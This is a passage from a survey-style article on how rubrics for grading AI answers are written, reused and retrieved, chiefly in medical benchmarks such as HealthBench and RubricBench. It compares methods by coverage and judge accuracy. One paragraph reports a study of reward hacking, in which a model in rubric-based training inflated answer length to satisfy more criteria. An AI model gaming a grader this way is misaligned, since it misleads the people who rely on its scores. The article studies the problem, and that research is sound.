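The full method covered the most of the physicians' requirements. A larger share of its own requirements matched the physicians' than GPT-4o's did, so it didn't gain coverage just by listing more. A judge without a rubric detected 18.5% of faults. A judge using the method's rubrics detected about twice as many, but gave both answers the same score in the remaining 61.8% of pairs.

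The size of the lead depends on which model does the matching. When Llama 3.3 70B replaced GPT-4.1, the general rubric's coverage rose from 4.2% to 28.5% and the full method's fell from 50.2% to 41.2%, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

The contribution of the medical sources is less clear. GPT-4o covered 40.8% of the requirements without looking anything up. Removing the step that works out the user's intent lowered the full method's coverage by 14.6 points, but removing the step that splits the evidence into atomic facts lowered it by only 0.4. Much of the agreement with physicians may therefore come from criteria about missing details and tone. Chen, Maiga and colleagues did not test the six steps without retrieved evidence, a comparison that would have shown what the references add.

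The rubrics also helped a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, revise its answers. Its score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 59.0% to 68.2%, compared with 65.7% when it revised using GPT-4o's rubrics and 64.4% when it revised without a rubric. Revising with the physicians' own rubrics raised the score to 74.1%.

Each rubric takes six model calls, about 10,900 tokens and 43 seconds. Combining the search results uses about half of the tokens. EvalAgent needs far more calls, roughly 230, mainly because it rates individual pages instead of using a list of approved sites. The delay would matter in a live conversation, but hardly at all for a benchmark.

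### Outdated and conflicting sources

A system that searches live pages can use a revised guideline soon after publication. But the same question may then get a different rubric a month later, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a fixed set of sources, collected by starting from a 2025 American lung cancer guideline and following its citations back three steps. An agent writes all 1,691 criteria for 92 questions from these sources. Other researchers can reproduce the rubrics, but the criteria will become outdated along with the guideline.

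Survey articles also become outdated. Yifei and colleagues tell each system to ignore work published after the survey, yet about 30% of the sources cited were newer. This changed coverage by only about 1.3% on average, but a rubric from an old survey can't give credit for a newer finding. For the question about beta-blockers and sleep apnea, one answer cited a 2023 study of 37,000 patients but got no credit on a criterion that required a particular drug comparison from 2000.

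When sources conflict, the generator may turn one side into a requirement. In another of Yifei and colleagues' examples, a criterion requires the answer to state that heat treatment makes two metal coatings more resistant to wear, with no allowance for contrary evidence. The answer cited a study in which treatment made almost no difference to one of the coatings. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, overlooked the contradiction and marked the criterion as mostly covered.

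When evidence conflicts, Chen, Sun and colleagues' agent ranks guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomized trials and observational studies. It records disagreements and gives priority to stronger evidence about similar patients. This rule is sensible, but it can fail when a new trial overturns a recommendation that is still in a guideline.

Linking each criterion to its source makes such problems easier to repair. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) link every physician-written criterion that makes a medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a document. If the document changes, the team can find the criteria that depend on it. An agent also flags criteria whose evidence is insufficient or doesn't apply to the patient, and physicians review what it flags.

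A criterion that doesn't match a guideline may still be correct. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, reports a check of 985 clinical criteria against guidelines. The criteria came from HealthBench Professional, a benchmark related to HealthBench. Guidelines supported 881 of them, did not mention 67 and contradicted 28. Gemini 3 Flash did the matching, with an assumed error rate of up to 3%, or about 30 criteria, so matching errors could account for many of the apparent contradictions.

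### Facts the user did not need

A medical page usually covers much more than one person's question. Chen, Maiga and colleagues show the rubric for a user who asks how many more years they can expect to live with mild heart trouble at 74. It awards 5 points for acknowledging that cardiovascular disease is a major cause of death in women and men, 4 for defining cardiovascular disease, and another 16 in total for warning about smoking and listing emergency symptoms. These four criteria account for 25 of the 69 positive points.

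No criterion requires an answer to give even a typical life expectancy for someone of that age. The rubric reasonably gives 10 points for not predicting a specific number without more information, but an answer could score very well and still leave the user with no idea of what to expect. The audit probably makes this worse because, under its instructions, an extra criterion is better than a missing clinical fact.

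Chen, Sun and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting facts into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have, each with its own weight. They also deduct a little for text that matches none of the criteria. The deduction discourages padding, but it can also penalize an answer for including a useful fact that the rubric's writer overlooked.

### Longer answers and higher coverage

Most criteria of this kind test whether an answer includes something, so a longer answer has more chances to pass. Yifei and colleagues asked for answers of about 250 words for this reason. They then lifted the limit for 225 questions:

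| System | Words, with limit → without | Coverage, with limit → without |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 220 → 177 | 66.8% → 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 269 → 241 | 69.9% → 67.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 264 → 246 | 65.0% → 63.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with retrieval | 239 → 300 | 63.6% → 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with web search | 330 → 483 | 70.2% → 71.4% |
| o4-mini deep research | 268 → 595 | 72.2% → 78.9% |
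| Sonar deep research | 267 → 1,431 | 76.2% → 85.3% |

In six of the seven systems, coverage moved in the same direction as length. Sonar gained nine points by writing more than five times as much. The score counts only what an answer includes and doesn't penalize added reading time, though some researchers would welcome the extra detail. Experts' answers to similar questions average 289 words. The contrast between expert and model answers can be greater in medicine. In *WHBench* (2026), clinicians' answers to questions about women's health average 94 words, while typical model answers are 200–500 words long.

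Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers. Median length at least roughly tripled from the concise to the detailed answers, and scores rose with length. Their criteria come from physicians, so the bias toward longer answers does not depend on a model-written rubric.

One remedy is to adjust the score for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a formula introduced with HealthBench Professional:

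adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

Here s is the original score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters, and c sets the size of the penalty. For HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, c is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 points out of 100. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. The adjusted scores imply that KMed-31B led by roughly 42 to 39 before the adjustment. Afterwards it trailed by 25 to 41. The choice of c can therefore change which model scores higher, and no single value will suit both a patient who wants a quick answer and a researcher who wants a review.

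Developers can also tune their systems to the length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose average answer fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters after its developers added a length cap. Its score on HealthBench Professional rose from 0.617 to 0.627.

Longer answers do not always score higher. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and HealthBench scores for small models (at most 0.08 in either direction), although average lengths varied little between the methods it compared. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were nearly identical (0.875 and 0.868). The judges seem to have rewarded extra words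 only when they added points to the answer.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model whose answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with whether an answer met criteria that require something to be absent. A rubric drawn from a survey or a medical page will mostly contain criteria that require something to be present, unless the generator also looks for errors and irrelevant material that an answer should leave out.

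## Criteria written by people, and their reuse for new prompts

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and the physicians who wrote its rubrics gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*).

In one conversation, a user reports that a patient with hemophilia has a large joint bleed and that the patient's blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. Ravichandran and colleagues list four of the criteria:

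- tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences (+10);
- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10);
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7);
- recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose (+8).

Their own medical assistant mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help. On these criteria it scores (7 − 10) ÷ 25 = −0.12. The first two criteria cover almost the same omission, so leaving out the call for help lowers the total by 20 points. This double counting may be deliberate, since the omission could be fatal, but developers try to remove the same kind of overlap from model-written rubrics.

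Papers that use HealthBench also differ in how they handle such negative scores. Ravichandran and colleagues' scoring code raises each one to 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps them and clips only the average over all conversations. If a second answer scored 0.50, the average would be 0.25 under the first rule and 0.19 under the second.

### How experts write a rubric, and what it costs

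Building HealthBench took 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). Even so, its rubrics can contain mistakes. *RubricRAG* reprints all 14 criteria for the woman in labor at a rural health post. One gives 7 points for saying that light pressure, among other things, may help a prolonged labor progress. Another takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. The same answer could easily meet both. Four of the criteria, worth 37 of the 75 positive points, reward some version of getting her to a better-equipped facility.

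Three people worked on each of Sharma and colleagues' research rubrics. The first wrote a prompt, often adapted from a forum question, and drafted its rubric. The second gave feedback until both were satisfied, and the third independently reviewed the result and made final changes. The rubrics also include negative criteria for likely mistakes, such as false statements and tangents.

This process should catch unclear wording and obvious gaps. It can't show how similar two people's rubrics would be if they wrote them separately, because the reviewers start from a colleague's draft. That draft could also anchor them, as could the drafts written by models that Sharma and colleagues avoided.

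The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt and just over an hour per criterion, although the total may include other work on the benchmark. At that rate, 5,000 prompts would take 140,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 70 people. A benchmark can reuse its criteria to judge many models, but nobody could spend this much time on every prompt a chatbot receives.

### How often experts agree

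HealthBench's agreement data cover how physicians apply criteria, not how they write them. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyse 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Usually two physicians judged each pairing of an answer with a criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairings.

For comparison, the physicians marked 77% of cases as meeting the criterion. If two graders passed 77% of cases at random, they would disagree on

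2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35%

of them. The physicians did better than that, but there is still a lot of disagreement for criteria that physicians had specifically validated by consensus.

Differences between individual physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement is not caused by a few unusually strict or lenient graders. The criterion being applied explains 4–7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting the worst criteria would probably help only a little.

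Missing information in the prompt makes more difference. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was. This fits Malaviya and colleagues' finding that some disagreement comes from different guesses about what the user wants. But the labels for uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

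Borgohain and Mariathas overstate the noise in verdicts by treating another 81.8% of the variation as noise specific to each case. Their statistical model has no term for the individual answer, so the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that both physicians passed and answers that both failed. Disagreement makes up roughly 60% of the variation, because the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18.

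Some of the disagreement between physicians may arise because the same physician would judge a case differently a second time. HealthBench's data can't be used to check this because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

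### Criteria that change during grading

People may also change the criteria after they see some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this *criteria drift*. They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user edits them, then marks sample outputs as good or bad. EvalGen uses those marks to choose among ways of checking each criterion.

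Nine software practitioners used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The default task was to check how well GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Drift took two forms, and five participants showed each form.

Participants sometimes wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output. Tkachenko and colleagues found a similar result with models, which identified more gaps in a rubric when given a flawed answer.

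In other cases, participants reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them required the extracted entities to be proper nouns and at first failed any output with an exception. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most entities. They may have been sensibly correcting a rule that was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to suit the model, which would be a problem for anyone comparing that model with another.

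The instruction not to extract hashtags caused a different problem. It had two possible meanings from the start, which became clear during grading. One participant took it to mean that a tweet with "#Nike" should not produce Nike as an entity at all, while another wanted Nike in the list without the symbol. Both had accepted the same written criterion, and EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hashtag character and so suited only the second participant.

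One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. If graders revise a criterion partway through, their early and late grades will follow different standards unless they go back over the outputs they have already graded.

The study is small, and its participants were mostly working on somebody else's task. Some of the drift may just be people getting to know that task, and a physician with years of practice might revise less. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would never fully settle, because people adapt them to whatever outputs they see. They compare graders to judges in court, who keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. The argument is plausible, but the study's 40-minute sessions were too short to test it.

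Later work gives some support to the idea that a fixed list is incomplete. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of the model's answers. This raised results on three benchmarks by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. The gain is evidence that the original rubrics missed something useful. It does not show that the people who wrote them would have changed their minds, because the method did not involve asking them to reconsider their criteria.

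The practical lesson for rubric writers is to read a varied set of answers first. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested reading at least 20. Including answers from several models would reduce the risk of fitting the criteria to the way one model tends to answer.

### Showing the generator rubrics for similar prompts

Since expert rubrics are so expensive, several methods try to reuse them. *RubricRAG*, from March 2026, does this in three steps:

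1. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar texts lie close together, finds the 20 prompts most similar to the new one in a collection with physician-written rubrics.
2. The generator receives those prompts and their complete rubrics as examples.
3. It writes a rubric for the new prompt, with positive and negative points.

Dhole and Agichtein, who developed the method, compared it with four others on 300 HealthBench prompts, using Qwen3-14B as the generator. In zero-shot prompting, the generator saw only instructions and the new prompt. In few-shot prompting, it also saw 20 randomly chosen examples. For the other two, they fine-tuned one version of the generator to reproduce physicians' rubrics and trained another by reinforcement learning, rewarding valid formatting, similarity to physicians' rubrics, variety and suitable length.

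They then used a model to score physician-written answers, once with each generated rubric and once with the physicians' rubric. The rank correlation in the table compares those two sets of scores.

| Method | Similarity in wording | Similarity in meaning | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Random examples | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
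| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Similar examples, reasoning on | 0.304 | 0.558 | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Similar examples, reasoning off | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.366 |

Rubrics that were more similar to the physicians' did not always give more similar scores. Reinforcement learning produced rubrics that were closer to the physicians' in wording and meaning than zero-shot rubrics were, but their scores agreed least with those from the physicians' rubrics. Compared with zero-shot rubrics, those produced by fine-tuning were further from the physicians' in meaning but agreed with them slightly better on scores.

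One likely reason is that the similarity measures compare only the text of the criteria, not their points. For example, the zero-shot rubric for the woman in labor takes away 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications", which a good answer should do. Five of its ten criteria have this mistake. An answer that did everything right would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a score of 0.

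If the mistake is common, it would explain why good answers averaged −0.035 under zero-shot rubrics. It would also mean that part of the benefit of examples does not come from their medical content, because even random examples show the generator how negative points work. With similar examples, the rubric for the same prompt has only one such mistake in 12 criteria.

When the generator reasoned before answering, the correlation was 0.466 with random examples and 0.495 with similar ones. The best result, 0.545, came from similar examples with reasoning turned off. There is no matching result for random examples, and the gap between 0.466 and 0.545 is not due to the choice of examples alone. Dhole and Agichtein suspect that the reasoning misled the generator. The reasoning may instead have used up some of the 1,024 tokens allowed for the output, leaving less room for the rubric.

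Similar examples did make the criteria more complete. At one similarity threshold, the share of physicians' criteria that the rubric missed fell from 56% with zero-shot prompting to 41%, and the unmatched rate fell from 56% to 42%. But the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from 13% to 17%. In a typical pair, one criterion rewards the answer for recommending a transfer and the other penalizes it for not recommending one. This pattern may well come from the physicians, who did the same in the hemophilia rubric.

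### Retrieving single criteria

A similar prompt can also have the wrong requirements. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, give the example of a user who wants a two-night hotel stay for at most $300 in total, including taxes and fees. The most similar earlier prompt might be about a family hotel for at most $300 per night. Its rubric would suggest the wrong limit and wouldn't mention fees. A rubric for a restaurant booking would be more useful, because it requires the total to include the service charge for large groups.

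Their method, RubricDuo, released in November 2026, tries to find such criteria. Before any new prompt arrives, a model works out what each old criterion checks and groups criteria with the same purpose under a shared concept, such as "budget compliance". The result is a graph that links each concept to its criteria and each criterion to its original prompt. For a new prompt, the method then works in two stages:

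1. The generator drafts a rubric from the relevant concepts and a few complete rubrics for similar prompts.
2. For each criterion in the draft, the method retrieves old criteria with the same concept, whatever their subject, and the generator adapts any details that apply.

Deng and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.7-flash as the generator and a DeepSeek model as the judge. They used 230 prompts from RubricBench and 255 from HealthBench. The table shows how often the judge picked the better of two answers.

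| Rubric | RubricBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| With random examples | 47.1% | 45.5% |
| RubricRAG | 50.7% | 47.6% |
| RubricDuo | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Human-written | 75.1% | 56.1% |

RubricDuo did best of the automatic methods on both, but on RubricBench it closed only about a fifth of the gap to human-written rubrics. The judge did better on RubricBench with RubricRAG's rubrics than with rubrics generated from the prompt alone, even though RubricRAG's were slightly less similar to the human-written ones (an F1 score of 38.1% against 39.1%).

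The graph seems to add little. When Deng and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary search for similar criteria but kept both stages, accuracy on RubricBench fell from 53.3% to 53.0%, a smaller difference than the variation between repeated runs. Refining the criteria one at a time mattered more. It raised accuracy by 3.2 points, so the draft alone scored about 50.1%, slightly below RubricRAG.

Using a newer model to generate the rubrics also removed most of the benefit. With Qwen3.8-flash, rubrics from the prompt alone reached 54.9%, and RubricDuo's reached 55.9%. The old criteria may mostly supply a weaker model with points that a stronger one generates without them. But the newer model's rubrics still scored about 19 points below the human-written ones.

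Old criteria also help more if they come from the same field as the new prompt. On HealthBench's medical prompts, RubricDuo's accuracy was 52.0% when it used other HealthBench criteria and 47.9% when it used RubricBench's mostly general criteria. Even the general criteria did better than rubrics written from the prompt alone, which reached 41.4% in the same test.

### Condensing many criteria into 29

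Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues reduced part of HealthBench to 29 criteria that can apply to many medical prompts, and did not use retrieval. They started with the rubrics for 477 conversations about health data tasks, such as writing up notes or interpreting test results. An embedding model grouped criteria with similar meanings. People then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled on one general criterion for each group. For example, a criterion about preserving a patient's details and another about not making up laboratory results both became part of a rule against inventing clinical information.

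Two experts checked 500 of the assignments, about a tenth of the total, and agreed on 95%. The check was lenient, because a specific criterion counted as a match if it related to one important part of the general one. It shows that the groups make sense, but it doesn't show that the general criteria keep what was useful in the specific ones.

Some of the 29 criteria clearly don't work well when reused for new prompts. One requires an answer to "include the correct differential diagnoses" (the conditions that could explain the symptoms). A physician writing a criterion for one patient could name those conditions, but this criterion leaves the judge to work them out. Another is that "the answer should provide a combination therapy", which must have been right for some patients but makes no sense as a general rule.

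Health-SCORE limits the harm from reusing criteria by selecting the ones relevant to each prompt. A model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5, and Health-SCORE keeps the most relevant, 11.5 on average. The selection matched the physicians' original rubrics 83% of the time. When GPT-5 received the selected criteria as guidance for its answer, it scored 0.597 on the physicians' rubrics for health data tasks, compared with 0.486 when it received all 29.

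Adding the selected criteria raised GPT-5's score for context awareness from 0.23 to 0.50, but its score for accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.69. This difference is roughly what one would expect, since a reminder to ask for missing information is useful in many conversations, while telling a model to be correct doesn't supply the facts.

These tests used the 29 criteria to improve answers, not to grade them. The criteria would probably work less well for grading than prompt-specific rubrics, judging by *RubricRAG*'s comparison of rubrics at different levels of detail. Two experts condensed the physicians' criteria in several weeks, far less than the 11 months HealthBench took, but they could do so only because the physicians had already written them.

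### Working out criteria from preferences

Choosing the better of two answers takes people less effort than writing criteria. People can often tell which answer is better before they can say why, as Shankar and colleagues' participants found. Several methods therefore give a model a prompt, two answers and a person's preference, and have it propose criteria that would explain the choice.

*OpenRubrics* (2025) derives criteria in three steps. The generator first turns the prompt's explicit requirements into hard rules. It then lists specific reasons why the chosen answer is better, and finally rewrites those reasons as general principles with no details about the topic. *Auto-Rubric* (2025), which is unrelated to Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit, extracts criteria from many pairs and condenses them into a small core set. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a method for grading images, filters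 out poor criteria by checking whether a judge using them reaches the original preference.

That check removes criteria that contradict the label, but it can't show which of the remaining ones mattered to the person. Suppose someone prefers draft A of the coffee talk to draft B, and draft A opens with a joke, is shorter, and doesn't claim that coffee causes productivity. A criterion based on any of these differences would reproduce the preference. The person may have cared only about the causal claim, and may have disliked the joke.

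The weighted score from earlier makes the problem clearer. If people choose the answer with the higher score, a preference for A over B shows only that

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) > 0

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are 1 if drafts A and B meet it and 0 if they don't. One inequality leaves room for many sets of weights. If both drafts meet a criterion, or both fail it, then aᵢ − bᵢ is 0 and the label carries no information about that criterion at all.

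*C2* (2026) suggests that a preference label only loosely limits the explanations a model can write. It had models write both helpful and misleading rubrics for 5,000 preference pairs. One model produced at least one of each for 4,903 pairs, and another did so for 4,648.

More pairs can narrow down the reasons for people's preferences. If a criterion has nothing to do with quality and is equally likely to favour either answer, it will match the preferences in all of ten pairs only about once in 1,000 tries. But more pairs don't help separate qualities that tend to go together. If better answers are usually longer, a criterion that rewards length will keep matching people's choices even if nobody cares about length.

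It also works only for criteria that apply to many prompts. A rule about presenting a correlation as proof might apply to a few pairs, and one about the dose for a particular patient to only one. This is a good reason for *OpenRubrics* to require general principles, but such principles leave out the details that help a judge most. The instructions in *QUBRIC* instead require each criterion to contain all the facts needed to apply it. That makes the judge's work easier, but each criterion may be supported by only one comparison.

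Methods also differ in how they treat requirements that both answers meet. The instructions for a comparison method in *SibylSense* (2026) tell the generator to avoid them because they don't help separate good answers from bad ones. But two competent answers about chest pain may both tell the user to call an ambulance, and a later answer that leaves this out should lose points. *QUBRIC* keeps such content as essential, but may also keep a mistake that both answers share. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) avoids the issue by writing criteria from the prompt alone, but the criteria are then again limited by what the generator knows.

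Like Rubricon and RubricArmor, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) has a model write a deliberately worse answer. This can reveal a requirement that both original answers met, but the model decides what counts as worse, so the new comparison is no longer based on a person's judgement.

Asking people for a short reason with each preference would settle some of these questions directly. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants graded outputs before choosing any criteria, and both were glad that EvalGen asked them to explain the bad marks they gave. In the coffee example, a note that the talk overstated its evidence would rule out the joke and the length as reasons for the preference.

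## How the source of the criteria changes a judge's verdict

One way to measure how much a rubric's source matters is to change only the rubric and keep the same judge and answers. Zhang and colleagues did this in March 2026 with RubricBench. It has 1,147 answer pairs, each labeled with the answer people preferred, so a judge's choice is either right or wrong.

### No rubric, the judge's own, or a human one

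The pairs come from existing preference datasets, including HelpSteer3 and PPE. Chat and coding make up 60% of them, and the rest cover science and mathematics, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one of these ways:

- The prompt has several requirements, some of which it may not state.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
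- Judge models make at least two reasoning errors when they compare the answers.

For the human-written rubrics, two annotators separately listed criteria after seeing the prompt but not the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only criteria both annotators agreed on and dropping anything subjective or non-essential. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

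Each judge chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
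| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge was more accurate when it wrote its own rubric, but usually by less than 7 points. Switching to the human rubric added another 22 to 28 points. GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate judge with human rubrics, but it was still 13 points more accurate than Gemini-3-Pro was with its own rubrics.

The gap was smallest for instruction following, where Gemini-3-Flash improved from 74.2% to 85.5%, probably because these prompts state more of what the user wants. It was largest for safety, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 91.3%. In one safety example, a user asks for a fetishistic description of a real singer's body. The human rubric requires a refusal, but the model's rubric rewards sensory detail, so the judge prefers the answer that complies. Safety pairs are 7% of the benchmark, though, and account for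 about 5 points of Gemini-3-Flash's 27-point gap.

A smaller test on 100 pairs helps to separate the rubric from the judge. Two people and a Gemini model each chose between the answers using both kinds of rubric:

| Who chose | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human rubric with Gemini's lowered the score by about 30 points, whether people or Gemini chose the answer. Replacing the people with Gemini lowered it by 7 to 9 points. Most of the gap comes from the criteria, because even careful graders reached the wrong verdict when they used Gemini's. The people were following the rubric they had, so this doesn't show that they couldn't have recognized the better answer.

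### More criteria from the same model

Sampling more rubrics per prompt did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini was right 48.0% of the time with 4 rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash stayed between 56.7% and 57.5%. Having the models revise their rubrics changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Gemini-3-Flash did better with more human criteria, reaching 75.4% with two randomly chosen from each human rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. Even with two, it did better than with a whole model-written rubric.

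Extra drafts from the model added little, as in the Rubricon test. Showing the generator sample answers doesn't always help either. *Support Vector Rubrics* reran Shen and colleagues' recursive decomposition on RubricBench with GPT-OSS-120B. The method scored 57.6%, slightly below the 59.0% for rubrics that the same model wrote directly.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the generated criteria with human ones. Across five generation methods, the generated rubrics covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. The method with the highest coverage starts from general criteria that people chose, so its result doesn't come from the model alone.

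### A request that no program could satisfy

One RubricBench user asks for generic Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB queries and handles "all the cases". The two database systems work differently, and the annotators considered full coverage unrealistic. Their rubric requires the answer to:

- acknowledge that it can't handle every case;
- say which queries it supports and which it doesn't;
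- provide code for the supported ones.

The first answer presents a partial converter as one that handles everything. The second explains that handling everything isn't feasible and proposes a limited version. The second answer wins under the human rubric.

The model's rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement that an answer can meet, and it also requires a particular library and code structure. The first answer scores better because it claims to be complete, and the second loses credit for admitting that it isn't. The judge applies the criteria as written and reaches the opposite verdict.

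Generating more criteria of this kind would make things worse, because each new check on the full converter would count against the honest answer. Before listing any criteria, the writer should have asked whether anyone could do what the user wants.

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that had the human rubric for this request and chose an answer because it would compile. They count this as a mistake because the answer's conversion logic consisted only of comments. They may be describing another pair of answers to the same prompt. If it is the same pair, the honest answer had no working converter, and it's less clear than it first appears which answer a user should prefer.

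### How far the result extends

The choice of pairs makes the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary prompts. Without a rubric, two of the seven judges did clearly worse than a coin flip, which would be surprising on a typical sample. GPT-4o was right 67.1% of the time without a rubric in Shen and colleagues' test on PPE, one of the datasets that RubricBench draws on. Much of this is explained by how Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs. They favoured pairs in which the longer or more polished answer is worse, and pairs on which judge models reason badly. Both rules lower the scores of models working without help, but there is no similar reason for them to lower scores with human rubrics.

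The gap between human rubrics and rubrics written from the prompt probably isn't limited to RubricBench. In Deng and colleagues' tests, human rubrics did better by 28 points on RubricBench and by 16 on HealthBench. Neither figure is an estimate of the gap on everyday chatbot prompts.

The unmatched rate also sounds worse than it is because Zhang and colleagues call it the hallucination rate, though an unmatched criterion is not necessarily invented. Under their rule, a generated criterion matches a human one only if essentially the same answers would pass and fail both. Suppose a person writes that the coffee talk must not present a correlation as proof, and a model writes that the talk should explain the limits of the evidence. The model's criterion is broader, so it would count as unmatched and the human one as missed. The senior reviewer had also removed non-essential criteria from the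 human lists, so a valid but optional generated criterion would usually have nothing to match.

At least two-thirds of the unmatched model-written criteria are probably relevant, given that 17.9% of all model-written criteria scored lowest in the earlier necessity ratings. But minor criteria can still cause wrong verdicts, as they did in the question about the capital of France. Optional criteria cause more wrong verdicts on RubricBench than they would on a random sample, because RubricBench has many polished but worse answers.

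The human and model rubrics also differ in how much effort went into them. Each human rubric took two annotators and a reviewer, who also checked some rubrics against other models' answers. The models mostly worked from a single request. The tests with more samples and revisions reduce this concern, but they cover only a few simple ways of using extra computation.

RubricBench did not test criteria drawn from outside sources. Search could supply facts that a generator lacks, but many of the published failures concern what the user needs, such as a refusal or a question about a missing interest rate. For the SQL request, advice pages might recommend the library that the model's rubric wrongly required. A page on how the two systems differ would be more useful, but only if the generator searched for one.

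*Support Vector Rubrics*, from June 2026, repeated the comparison with newer judges. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own, so its rubrics did not help. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that a model-written rubric can do more harm than having none. RubricBench gives only limited support for this, since most judges improved slightly, but the rubric for the SQL request shows how a rubric can do harm.

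The same paper reports a method that closes nearly the whole gap without new human rubrics. The method learns a bank of reusable criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs, then selects and weights six for each prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics.

The training pairs behind this result come from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's sources. The team removed examples that shared long runs of words with the test sets, but the remaining ones may still reflect the same annotators' tastes. The judge also sees both answers together, and its preference on each criterion adds to the score, so some of the gain may come from the scoring method. The learned criteria were weakest on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%. Still, the result suggests that models' own rubrics fall short partly because the request contains no information about which differences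 people care about.

### What the judge has to know

A criterion that states the required fact, as with the acetaminophen dosage, should need less knowledge from the judge than one that asks for "all relevant facts". *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (August 2026) tests this directly. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams. The researcher removed parts of the grading material one at a time and measured agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation.

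| What the judge had | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Official answer (where published), criteria and scoring levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

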